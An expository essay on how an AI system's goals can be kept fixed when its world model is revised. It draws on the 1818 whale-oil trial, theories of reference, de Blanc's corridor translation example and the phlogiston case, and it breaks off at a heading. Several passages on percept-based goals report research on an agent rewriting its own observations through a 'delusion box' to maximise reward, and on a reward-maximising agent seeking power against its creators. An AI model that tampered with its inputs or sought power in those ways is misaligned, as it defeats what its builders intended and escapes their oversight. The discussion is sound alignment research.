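# Keeping an AI System's Goals Fixed When Its Model of the World Is Revised

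## How a goal depends on a model of the world, and how words refer

An AI system that plans its actions uses a model of the world, and its builders usually define its goal in terms of things in that model, such as atoms, people or temperatures. A system that learns may later replace the model with a better one built from different parts. The old goal can then refer to nothing in the new model, to several things, or to the wrong thing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for cases where an agent's goal is not well defined in its revised model. Legislators and scientists have had the same problem with their own words for much longer, and a New York trial from 1818 is a simple example.

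A New York state law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil on sale in the state, and set a penalty of $25 for every uninspected barrel. The law was meant to protect the public from contaminated oil, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. Samuel Judd, an oil merchant, bought three uninspected barrels of sperm whale oil. When the inspector, James Maurice, tried to collect the penalty, Judd argued that the oil was not fish oil because a whale is not a fish.

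The Mayor's Court heard the case on 30 and 31 December. Samuel Latham Mitchill, the city's leading naturalist, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers argued instead that words in a law for the whole community have the meaning the community gives them, and most New Yorkers at the time considered whales fish. The presiding judge, Richard Riker, told the jurors to acquit Judd if they found either that whales were not fish or that whale oil was not fish oil. The jurors found for Maurice after fifteen minutes.

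Judd asked for a new trial. Riker knew that the legislature was considering a new fish oil bill and delayed his ruling until it passed. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. According to *On Whales and Fish* (Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, 2020), Riker then reasoned that the legislature would not have needed to remove whale oil from the old law if that law had never covered it, and Judd had to pay.

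The oil law was a written objective affected by a revised classification. When Linnaeus moved whales out of the fishes in 1758, the whales and their oil stayed the same, but "fish oil" could now mean more than one thing. The historian D. Graham Burnett (2009) counts four groups whose knowledge of whales the court heard: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and traders. The law covered whale oil if "fish oil" was read in its everyday sense, but not if it was read as zoologists or the market used it. One merchant thought the two oils as different as molasses and sugar. Even the zoological reading was less settled than Mitchill suggested. In *All the Fish of the Sea*, a review of Burnett's book on the trial, Harriet Ritvo notes that experts agreed whales were mammals but disagreed about which features of an animal should decide its class.

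More zoology would not have settled the dispute. Mitchill was still supplying it in May 1820, when he wrote in a letter that whales have eyelids, a passage for hearing, and the bones of an arm inside each fin (reprinted in the Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?*, 2018). This was all true, and Maurice's side could have accepted it. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Cetacean semantics* (2014) that the trial depended on what the statute meant by "fish oil", not on whether whales are fish. Even a complete description of the whale would not show what the statute meant.

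### Goals written over a model

A *world model* is the representation a system uses to predict what will happen and what its actions will do. The model's *ontology* is the kinds of things, states and variables it contains. Many New Yorkers in 1818 still divided animals as the Bible does, into creatures of the sea, the air and the earth, whereas Mitchill's ontology included mammals. Some of a model's variables are *latent*, meaning the system does not observe them directly but uses them to explain what it does observe. For example, an inspector can see an oil's colour and smell it, but he has to infer which animal it came from, so the animal is a latent variable.

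A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state or history a number saying how desirable it is. Write $O_0$ for the set of states in the old model and $O_1$ for the set in the new one. The utility function is then a rule $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes an old state and returns a number. Hand it a state from $O_1$ and it returns nothing, because it has no entry for such a thing. Someone, or some procedure, has to supply a link from the new states back to the old, and $U$ does not include one. (De Blanc computes a link by comparing the structure of the two models.)

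De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces it, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, the goal becomes undefined because it depends on a quantity the new model doesn't have. An entry on the forum LessWrong compares this to a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense.

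"Fish oil" in 1818 was *ambiguous* instead. The revised classification contained several things the old term could refer to, called candidate referents, and whether Judd's barrels counted as fish oil depended on which one was chosen.

A goal can also be *misdirected*, which is harder to notice because every outcome still has a utility, even where that utility is wrong. Suppose a hospital's planning system has the goal of minimising deaths, and its first model has a single variable for death, which switches on when a heart stops. A later model separates a stopped heart from the irreversible loss of vital functions. If the goal stays attached to the stopped heart, the system will count a successful open-heart operation, in which surgeons stop the heart on purpose, as a death.

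### What makes a word refer

*Rebinding* means attaching an old goal term to something in the revised model. To do this well, a system needs to know what the term was originally about. Philosophers ask the same question about words, and have proposed several accounts of what establishes *reference*, the relation between a term and the thing or kind in the world that it picks out.

On the *description theory*, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. "Jack the Ripper", for example, refers to whoever committed a certain series of murders. If each murder turned out to have a different culprit, the name would refer to nobody. Saul Kripke, the philosopher who did most to discredit the theory for ordinary names, accepted it for "Jack the Ripper".

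However, a description may fit the wrong thing. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that has all the familiar surface properties of water but is not H₂O. The liquid fits everything that ordinary speakers associate with "water", but *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports that the standard judgement among philosophers of language is that it is not water. A description may also fail to fit the right thing, because people can be badly mistaken about a substance and still be talking about it.

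Such cases led many philosophers to the *causal theory*. As philosophers of science usually put it, a term refers to whatever its first users were in causal contact with when they introduced it. For example, "water" refers to the stuff people were drinking when they named it, whatever they believed about it. On this theory, somebody first singles out a thing or a sample and attaches a word to it. Later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones, meaning to use it for the same thing, and they succeed even if they could not identify that thing themselves or have forgotten how anyone first described it.

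Panu Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, argues that the usual formulation of the causal theory of reference is a caricature. In Kripke's account, the causal chain runs between speakers, from the earliest users of a word to the latest, and need not include the object. Kripke also allowed people to name a thing by describing it. The correction is fair, and it matters for specifying a goal. If a word was introduced by a bad description, passing the word on faithfully will not fix the description. Pointing at a sample still requires words to say which kind is meant, because a sample belongs to many kinds at once.

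It is also hard to say how terms refer to things that nobody can point at. If a theoretical term referred to whatever causes the effects it was introduced to explain, then, as Howard Sankey observes in *Translation Failure Between Theories*, it could hardly ever fail to refer, since most effects have some cause. Yet scientists quite often conclude that a supposed entity never existed. The *causal-descriptive theory* therefore adds the condition that whatever caused the original phenomena must also fit a core description. "Neptune" refers to whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, provided that it is a planet. Astronomers introduced "Vulcan" in the same way, for a planet that would explain an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. General relativity eventually explained the oddity by a cause that was not a planet, so "Vulcan" does not refer to anything.

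Philosophers who favour a mixed account disagree about how much the core description should contain. If it contains too much, every correction to the theory leaves the term without a referent, but if it contains too little, the term can refer to anything. Sankey cites Robert Nola, who thinks it is enough to describe the mechanism by which the entity produces its effects, and Berent Enç, who also wants to include the properties that make the entity the kind of thing it is.

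The past use of a word may also leave open whether it applies to new things. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña retell a thought experiment about islanders who use the word "ave" for birds, the only flying things they know. If the islanders first see an aeroplane flying overhead, they call it an ave, and decide when it lands that not all aves are alive. If they first see it parked on the ground, they call it something else, and decide when it takes off that things other than aves can fly. Either way, they think they have kept the word's original meaning. Similarly, two copies of an AI system with the same goal might end up with the same evidence but pursue different things, because the evidence reached them in a different order.

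### Kuhn's challenge

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the survival of scientific terms a famous problem with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He held that key terms change their meaning across a scientific revolution, so nobody can fully translate the old theory's claims into the language of the new one. Kuhn called this *incommensurability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* traces the word to geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit measures both exactly. In one of Kuhn's examples, chemists on one side of a revolution class solutions as compounds, while those on the other class them as mixtures. On his view, the meaning of each term depends on its connections with others, so a change in the meaning of "compound" also affects the meanings of related terms.

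If the old and new theories are about different things, it is hard to say that the new one is closer to the truth. The consequence would be worse for goals, because nothing in the revised model would be what the old goal was about, and every rebinding of the goal to the new model would amount to choosing a new goal.

Many philosophers thought that the causal theory answered Kuhn. If reference does not depend on what speakers believe, it can stay the same while their beliefs change. Two theories can then refer to the same thing and disagree about it, and one may be right and the other wrong. Raatikainen adds that only some terms need to work this way for the theories to have common ground on which to compare them.

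*Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, by Jacob McDowell, collects passages in which Kuhn calls the causal analysis "a great advance" but still holds on to incommensurability. Kuhn's later writings treat incommensurability as local, confined mainly to terms for kinds. Most words keep their meaning, so people can still use them to compare theories. The difficulty arises because, within one classification, one kind may contain another or the two may share no members, but they may not partly overlap. The old kind "fish" and the kind "mammal" both include whales, though neither kind contains the other, so a naturalist cannot simply add the old "fish" to Mitchill's scheme. The naturalist can still learn how the old word worked, much as one learns a foreign language, and then say which animals it covered.

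Sankey distinguishes translation from reference. A term can lack an exact translation in a new theory, because people fixed its reference through causes or kinds that the new theory rejects, and still refer to something that exists according to the new theory. A goal may therefore survive a change of theory even if its terms can't be translated. For example, an inspector can do his job without a synonym for "fish oil" as long as he knows which barrels to open.

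### Six ways to say what a goal is about

A utility function over latent variables raises the same question of reference as a word does. The variable "fish oil" is a label inside the system's model, and something has to connect it to the oil. When the model changes, the system has to rely on that connection. A *specification strategy* is a way of fixing what a goal is about. Suppose New York had assigned oil inspection to an AI system. Its designers could have written the goal in at least six ways.

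| Strategy | What fixes the target | The oil goal, written that way |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A list of properties | Inspect oil from any animal that has fins and lives in the sea. |
| Sample | An example, and sameness of kind | Inspect any oil of the same kind as the oil in these reference casks. |
| Causal role | What the target brings about | Inspect any oil containing whatever spoiled the oil that buyers complained of. |
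| Structure | The target's place among the other parts of the model | Inspect whichever oil has the pattern of sources, uses and substitutes that fish oil had in the old model. |
| Measurement | The reading of an instrument or sensor | Inspect any oil that gives a reading in this range on this gauge. |
| Deference | The judgement of certain people | Inspect whatever the legislators would want inspected once they understood the facts. |

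The description goal applies to Judd's whale oil, but the causal-role goal applies only if the oil happens to be contaminated. The choice of strategy can therefore decide a case before anyone considers the facts about whales.

The description, sample and causal-role strategies draw on the three theories of reference, and the structural strategy is de Blanc's. Under the measurement strategy, a goal is written purely over the agent's inputs. De Blanc points out that such a goal never becomes undefined, because the agent's possible inputs stay the same when its model of their causes changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a universal agent, has such a goal because it maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those effects,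 which the agent may try to manipulate. A gauge that a merchant can tamper with has the same defect. Deference is roughly what New York resorted to when the question returned to the legislature.

A goal *carries over* if, after the revision, it still ranks outcomes and does so in a way that the people who set it would accept. A utility function that assigns zero to every state in the new model is well defined, but it doesn't rank any state above another. In the hospital example, a utility function that ranks outcomes by stopped hearts gives a full ranking that no doctor would accept.

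The oil law met the first half of the test after the jury's verdict, because inspectors then knew what to inspect. It did badly on the second half. Even if Riker was right that the old words covered whale oil, the legislators changed the words when faced with that result. So a term can keep its reference through a revision and still leave people with a rule they do not want. The amendment is imperfect evidence of what the original drafters intended, since oil merchants had money at stake and were angry about the inspections. But Phillips traces the statute to fraud in what is now called fish liver oil, and the new law drew the line there.

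What people would accept also varies from word to word. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña compare "dead" with "fruit". Doctors once pronounced people dead who were in temporary cardiac arrest and could have recovered. Those doctors were wrong by their own standard, because they had always used "dead" to mean the real, irreversible condition, and when medicine improved they gave up the old signs of death. Botany has not changed how cooks use "fruit". In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) the US Supreme Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit but held that they were taxable as vegetables, and hardly anyone thinks it was wrong. Science revised a classification in both cases, but a goal about death should follow the revision and a goal about what to serve for dessert should ignore it.

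Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think that "fish" in 1818 resembled both words in some ways, and they decline to say whether the jury was right. The philosopher John Dupré claims in The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* that whales really were fish until people stopped calling them so. Whichever view is correct, a designer has to know which sort of term a goal contains, and can't tell from the term alone.

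The comparison with words has important limits. Scientists who find that a term no longer has a clear referent can discuss it, split it in two, or drop it, and legislators can amend a statute. A fixed utility function has no way to revise itself or to detect that the numbers it returns no longer track what anybody wanted. A community can also use two senses of "fruit" for centuries, whereas an agent choosing between actions needs a single ranking when it acts. Finally, a jury applies a word to the barrels in front of it, while a system that maximises a quantity searches for the cases that score highest, which may well be those where the candidate referents differ most.

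Writing deference into the goal reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because "the legislators" and "what they would want" are also terms in the system's model, which a revision can change. De Blanc suggests that, before the agent is switched on, the programmer write the utility function over one model that people can understand and a procedure translate it into every other model the agent might adopt.

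## A corridor that turns out longer: translating a goal between two small models

De Blanc's proposal needs a procedure that translates a goal written over one model into its nearest equivalent in another. The 2011 paper works one out for a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares, but its utility function assigns values to only four.

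### The two corridors as matrices

Both corridors are *finite state models*, which have a fixed list of hidden states, here the squares. At each time step the agent outputs a motor symbol (left or right), the model moves to its next state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The next state depends on the current state and the action, while the sensor symbol depends only on the new state. Either step may involve chance.

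A few tables of probabilities describe the whole model. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose column $j$ lists the probabilities of the next state if the agent takes that action in state $j$. A single output matrix $A$ lists, in column $j$, the probabilities of each sensor reading in state $j$. For the old corridor, the first four rows below are the matrix for a step right, $T_0^R$, and the last three are the output matrix, $A_0$:

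| | In square 1 | In square 2 | In square 3 | In square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step right leads to square 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step right leads to square 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step right leads to square 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step right leads to square 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor reads "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor reads "neither end" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor reads "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

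The third column of $T_0^R$ has its 1 in the fourth row because a step right from square 3 leads to square 4. The two middle columns of $A_0$ are identical, so the agent cannot tell squares 2 and 3 apart by looking. The new corridor's matrices follow the same pattern with one more square in the middle.

### The map from new states to old ones

The utility function $U$ accepts only old states. To value a new state, the agent therefore has to convert it into an old one, and the map it needs runs from the new model back to the old: $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$. The translated goal is $U \circ \phi$, which means "apply $\phi$, then look up the utility". A new state may have no exact counterpart, so $\phi$ returns a probability for each old state, and the new state's value is the average of the old utilities weighted by those probabilities:

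$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{r} \phi_{rs}\, U(r)$$

De Blanc sets three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of their states, $\phi$ should be a one-to-one matching that preserves the structure.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly such a matching.

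Only the last of these matters in practice, since an agent has no reason to switch to an identical model. The argument for it is that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore the other.

De Blanc makes "nearly" precise with *bisimulation*, an idea from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can imitate the other step by step. This requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. To predict a step in the new corridor using only the old model, the agent converts its new square to an old one with $\phi$, takes the step in the old model, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If the maps are good, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ will be close to the true matrix $T_1^x$. The sensor readings should agree too, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$.

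The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is zero if the two distributions are the same. It grows as $Q$ gives less probability to things that actually happen, and it is infinite if $Q$ rules out something that can happen. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, and then looks for the pair of maps that minimises

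$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, and the shapes then do not fit together. The version here follows the paper's own description in words.)

In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader asked why the paper uses this divergence, which is not symmetrical, meaning that $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ and $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ usually differ. The objective as a whole treats the two models alike, because each has to imitate the other. But the paper gives no argument for choosing this measure over the alternatives, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc.

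### What the search found

De Blanc searched by hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Different starts ended in different places. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
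| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a new square, and each row is an old one. The new end squares match the old end squares, new square 2 matches old square 2, and new square 4 matches old square 3. The new middle square is split almost evenly between the two old middle squares.

The imitation is imperfect because the old model has one fewer square. When the agent steps right from new square 2, it arrives at new square 3, but the route through the old model gives that square a probability of only 0.283 and gives square 4 a probability of 0.715. De Blanc also remarks that converting a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end squares, but the new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

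None of this affects the goal of standing at the right end. Its translated values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the agent walks to the end of the longer corridor. De Blanc had thought beforehand that this was the most plausible answer, though he would have reluctantly accepted the square just before the end.

### A goal in the middle of the corridor

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can detect when it has reached it. If the goal had instead been to stand on the old third square, the same $\phi$ would give a less satisfactory result.

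| Goal in the old corridor | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The third square in the old corridor was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer corridor, those are different squares. The map gives full value to the square next to the right end and about half to the one third from the left.

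Suppose one person set the goal because a pipe drips on the third square from the entrance, and another set it because there is a socket beside the far wall. In the four-square model, both would write the same utility function, (0, 0, 1, 0). Any procedure that receives only this function and the two models must give both people the same translation, so it can't give each of them what they wanted. A better measure of closeness would not help, because the missing information was never in the old model.

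The preference for the far wall seems to arise because the objective scores maps by comparing the two models one action at a time. A step right from the old third square brings the agent to a visible end, and so does a step right from new square 4, but not from new square 3. The old square was third from the left because two steps left reached the other end, but no term in the objective compares the results of two actions in a row.

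Looking further ahead would weaken the preference without reversing it. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between states of two different models that takes later steps into account. It adds the difference in immediate reward to the distance between the states that follow, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and takes the largest such sum over all actions. They prove that two states' best achievable values never differ by more than this distance. But the method presupposes the goal that de Blanc is trying to translate, because it relies on rewards already in the models, and without them every distance would be zero.

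The comparison can use sensor readings instead of rewards. If a difference in reading counts as 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the old third square is at a distance of 4.26 from new square 4 and 4.74 from new square 3. The first distance is exactly $\gamma$ times the second. New square 4, at the far wall, is the closer match only because the agent would detect a discrepancy one step later from there than from new square 3, which has nothing to do with pipes or sockets.

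The damage is small in this corridor because the agent can stand still only at an end. If it adds up utility over time, it will step back and forth between new squares 3 and 4, which serves both people as well as any behavior could. If it could stand still anywhere, it would settle on square 4 under the same values.

### Evidence and preferences that the models leave out

In a reply to the paper, Colthurst (2013) suggests that an agent shouldn't usually have to construct $\phi$, because the evidence that led it to change models will normally also suggest how the old states relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities and also supplied the rule for combining them.

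Evidence about where the agent overlooked a square helps with the corridor. The old third square is now the fourth if the overlooked square was to its left, and still the third if it was to its right. The finished models are the same in either case, so de Blanc's method, which uses only the models, returns the same map for both. This evidence would satisfy the person with the dripping pipe if the pipe hangs over the old third square. It would not satisfy the person with the socket unless that square were still beside the wall.

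Colthurst's larger complaint is that $U \circ \phi$ may be the wrong goal even when $\phi$ is right. Suppose an agent lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is its position. It then discovers that there are really a hundred positions, ten for each old one. The translated utility rises only once every ten positions, so the agent gains by moving from 89 to 90 but gains nothing by going on to 99. Its builders presumably wanted it to keep going. A comment under the reply points out that de Blanc's $\phi$ is probabilistic, so the values could rise gradually between one old position and the next. This would require the search to happen to produce such a map.

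Colthurst would consider every utility function whose average over each group of new states equals the old value, and pick the one that scores best on a prior. The prior would favour functions that are smooth, simple, or unaffected by symmetries of the world. (The natural smooth candidate, position divided by ten, misses the averages by a constant 0.45, which doesn't affect any choice.) Colthurst calls such a prior a set of "meta-preferences" and says the designer has to supply it. This seems right, and it means mathematics alone does not complete the translation. Smoothness also doesn't help choose between the two readings of the third square, because they are equally smooth.

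### What the method takes for granted

De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same when its model changes. This prevents the method from confusing the two ends of the corridor. The corridor is symmetrical, so if the method could ignore the labels "left" and "right", a map that flipped the corridor end to end would score just as well as the correct one and send the agent to the wrong wall. The assumption also gives the method some protection from the mathematician Max Newman's objection that a purely structural description fits almost anything.

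The method does not protect goals that depend on differences the sensors can't detect. For example, two hidden states, a sealed barrel of whale oil and a sealed barrel of cod liver oil, might produce the same gauge readings whatever the agent does. Swapping the two states leaves every matrix unchanged, so if the goal concerns only one of them, the method provides no basis for choosing which.

The requirement that similar models have a similar map is also weaker than it looks, because two models can both predict well and still have very different parts. More recent work on "natural latents" is an attempt to establish when two good models must share a variable. The paper's motivating example is the change from classical to quantum physics, but the corridor only gains a square. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term "ontological crisis"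 covers several problems of very unequal difficulty. The easier ones involve a change in the level of detail, where a *bridge law*, a law containing terms from both theories, connects the old category to the new. The corridor is one of these easier cases, and it already has a goal that the method cannot settle.

The method is also intractable for large models, as de Blanc acknowledges. The two maps for the corridor have 40 entries between them. A model with twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a pair of maps between two such models would have about two trillion entries. Different runs of hill climbing can stop at different maps, so two copies of an agent might translate the same goal differently. De Blanc leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths and replaced sensors to others. One reader in the online discussion thought that looking for specific algorithms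 at this stage was "doomed or at least highly premature", and the corridor example gives some support to "highly premature".

### Goals over sensor readings

A goal needs no translation if it refers only to the agent's *percepts*, the inputs it receives. AIXI has such a goal. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) divides each input into an ordinary observation and a reward, and AIXI chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal model of agents that revise their causal models, similarly makes utility a variable and suggests that the agent can always observe it.

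In the corridor this works well for the original goal, which becomes "receive the reading for the right end". The third square is harder to specify because it looks the same as the second. The designer would have to use a history of actions and readings, such as "two steps right of where I last saw the left end" or "one step left of where I last saw the right end". Both descriptions refer to the same square in the old corridor but to different squares in the new one. So a goal over percepts still works here after the revision, and is unambiguous, but only because the designer had to choose between the pipe and the socket when writing it.

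De Blanc objected that builders care about the world and that an agent may manipulate its own inputs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out an argument by Ring and Orseau that shows when an agent would do this. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations. Using the box always gives the maximum reward of 1, while the average reward without it is some $r$ below 1. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the box existing, its expected reward is at least $p$ if it uses the box and at most $rp + (1-p)$ if it doesn't. As the agent explores and $p$ approaches 1, using the box becomes the better choice. An agent in the corridor that wanted only the right-end reading could then use the box to get that reading without moving.

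More general utility functions don't remove the difficulty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of goals, partly because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense. But these goals are still rankings of histories of actions and percepts, so a builder who wants something to happen in the world has to say which histories would show that it had happened.

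Hibbard's own solution is to have the agent learn a model first and then compute utility from it. In one example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, and the sensors show two of them. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite its sensor readings but doesn't, because the environment occasionally changes at random, and the third variable would be harder to infer if the agent stopped observing those changes.

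The drawback is that the goal is once again about the contents of a model. The designer cannot know in advance what the learned model will contain, so has to write a specification, here "the environment variable that the sensors do not show", and let the agent find what fits. Hibbard acknowledges that nothing may fit, or several things may, and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this. That is reasonable for a first model but less so for later ones, which may contain things the designer has never heard of.

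### When an exact linear translation exists

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an exact condition for one kind of translation. It considers people who judge an AI system's behaviour by their own concepts, while the system represents the same events with different and perhaps better ones. It describes any course of events $\xi$ by a list of feature strengths, $\lambda(\xi)$ in the person's ontology and $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ in the system's. The person's goal is a list of weights $R$, one for each feature, and the value of $\xi$ is the weighted sum $\langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle$.

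A *linear ontology translation* is a fixed matrix $\Psi$ that turns the system's features into the person's for every possible course of events, so that $\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)$. If there is one, the goal moves with it:

$$\langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \hat\lambda(\xi), \Psi^{\top} R\rangle$$

The weights in the system's ontology are therefore $\Psi^{\top}R$, where $\Psi^{\top}$ is $\Psi$ with its rows and columns exchanged. This is the same operation as $U \circ \phi$, which multiplies the old values by a transposed matrix. De Blanc searches for the best available map and accepts an approximation, whereas Lang and Forré require every old feature to be exactly a fixed weighted sum of new ones. A rectangle's area doesn't meet this requirement if the new features are its width and height, because area is their product. Lang and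 Forré leave approximate and non-linear translations to future work.

Their theory does not require anyone to write $\Psi$ down. If $\Psi$ exists and also correctly translates what the person believes after seeing only part of the events, the system's features can express the person's goal. The system can then learn the weights from the person's ratings if the rated cases are varied enough.

Under New York's oil law, the condition allows two different translations. Let the old feature be barrels of fish oil, with a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel, and let the new features be barrels of fish liver oil and barrels of whale oil. If "fish oil" covered both, $\Psi$ is the row $(1, 1)$ and the penalty is $25 for each uninspected barrel of either kind. If it covered only oil from what zoologists call fish, $\Psi$ is $(1, 0)$ and whale oil carries no penalty. Both translations are linear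 and exact. To choose between them, somebody first has to fill in $\lambda$ for Judd's three barrels, which is what the jury had to decide.

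## Phlogiston and dephlogisticated air

In the corridor, every new square had at least a rough counterpart among the old ones. Other revisions remove part of the old model and put nothing in its place. In the late eighteenth century, for example, chemists gradually stopped explaining fire by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Yet Joseph Priestley, one of the last defenders of phlogiston, had collected a real gas that he named "dephlogisticated air", which was oxygen. A goal about phlogiston and a goal about dephlogisticated air therefore need different treatment after the revision, even though one name derives from the other.

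### Burning as the release of a substance

The German chemist Georg Stahl coined the word "phlogiston" for an idea that went back to Johann Becher. According to the notes to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, the theory was that anything that burns contains phlogiston and gives it off while burning. Air can hold only so much of it, so a candle in a closed jar goes out once the air is full. Animals give off phlogiston when they breathe. In this theory, a metal is a compound of phlogiston and an earthy powder called a *calx*. Heating the metal in air drives out the phlogiston and leaves the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal puts phlogiston back and restores the metal.

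Much of this was right. Burning, breathing and the change from metal to calx are related, though they look nothing alike, and smelting does turn calx back into metal. Priestley also knew that growing plants restore air that flames or animals have spoiled, which the theory explained as plants removing phlogiston from the air.

### Priestley's experiment

On 1 August 1774 Priestley focused sunlight on the red calx of mercury with a lens twelve inches across. The calx was in an upturned vessel full of liquid mercury, so that any gas would collect at the top. Gas came off readily. Water did not absorb it, and a candle burned in it with a remarkably vigorous flame.

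Priestley took seven months to realize that his gas was new. At first he mistook it for one he already knew, now called nitrous oxide, in which a candle can burn brightly but an animal cannot live. On 1 March 1775 he tried his standard test for the goodness of air, mixing two measures of the sample with one of nitric oxide over water. Nitric oxide and oxygen form a red gas that dissolves in the water, so the mixture shrinks. With common air, the three measures shrink to about 1.8. With pure oxygen they shrink only a little further, to 1.5, because the nitric oxide runs out first. Priestley got about the result he expected from common air, so he concluded that the gas was common air.

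A week later Priestley put a mouse into the gas. It would have lived for about a quarter of an hour in the same amount of common air, but it was still alive after half an hour, and then survived another half-hour in what remained. Priestley went back to his test, added more nitric oxide, and judged the gas to be between four and five times as good as common air. His figure was close to correct, since air is about one-fifth oxygen, but his explanation was wrong. He reasoned that the gas could take up so much phlogiston because it had so little to begin with, so he named it "dephlogisticated air".

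### Lavoisier's theory

Priestley had mentioned the gas to Antoine Lavoisier in Paris in October 1774, and Lavoisier began similar experiments in November. Over the following years he built a theory in which a burning body takes something from the air instead of releasing something into it. In this theory, metals are simple substances, and a calx is a metal combined with oxygen. The red calx had taken up oxygen from the air when it formed, and the heat from Priestley's lens had driven the oxygen out again.

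Schurz and Votsis (2014) compare the two theories reaction by reaction in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*. The first two rows below follow their comparison, and the third adds smelting.

| Process | With phlogiston | With oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Metal turns to calx | The metal, a compound, loses its phlogiston to the air | The metal, a simple substance, combines with oxygen from the air |
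| Metal dissolves in acid | The calx joins the acid to make a salt, and phlogiston escapes as "inflammable air" | The metal replaces the hydrogen in the acid to make a salt, and the hydrogen escapes |
| Charcoal turns calx to metal | The calx takes phlogiston from the charcoal | The charcoal takes oxygen from the calx |

The two sides agreed about which powders and gases went in and came out. They disagreed about which of them were compounds.

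Most metals gain weight when they turn to calx, which eventually counted heavily against the phlogiston theory because it held that they were losing something. Defenders commonly replied that phlogiston was lighter than air, but according to Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, they had no independent way to test this. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that even the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks the evidence of the 1780s defeated phlogiston, grants that the phlogiston and oxygen theories at first fitted the facts about equally well. Priestley understood the oxygen theory well. In a later defence of phlogiston, excerpted in Le Moyne College's *Joseph Priestley (1733-1804)*, he stated both accounts of metals clearly and kept to his own.

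### Two simple theories of reference, two bad verdicts

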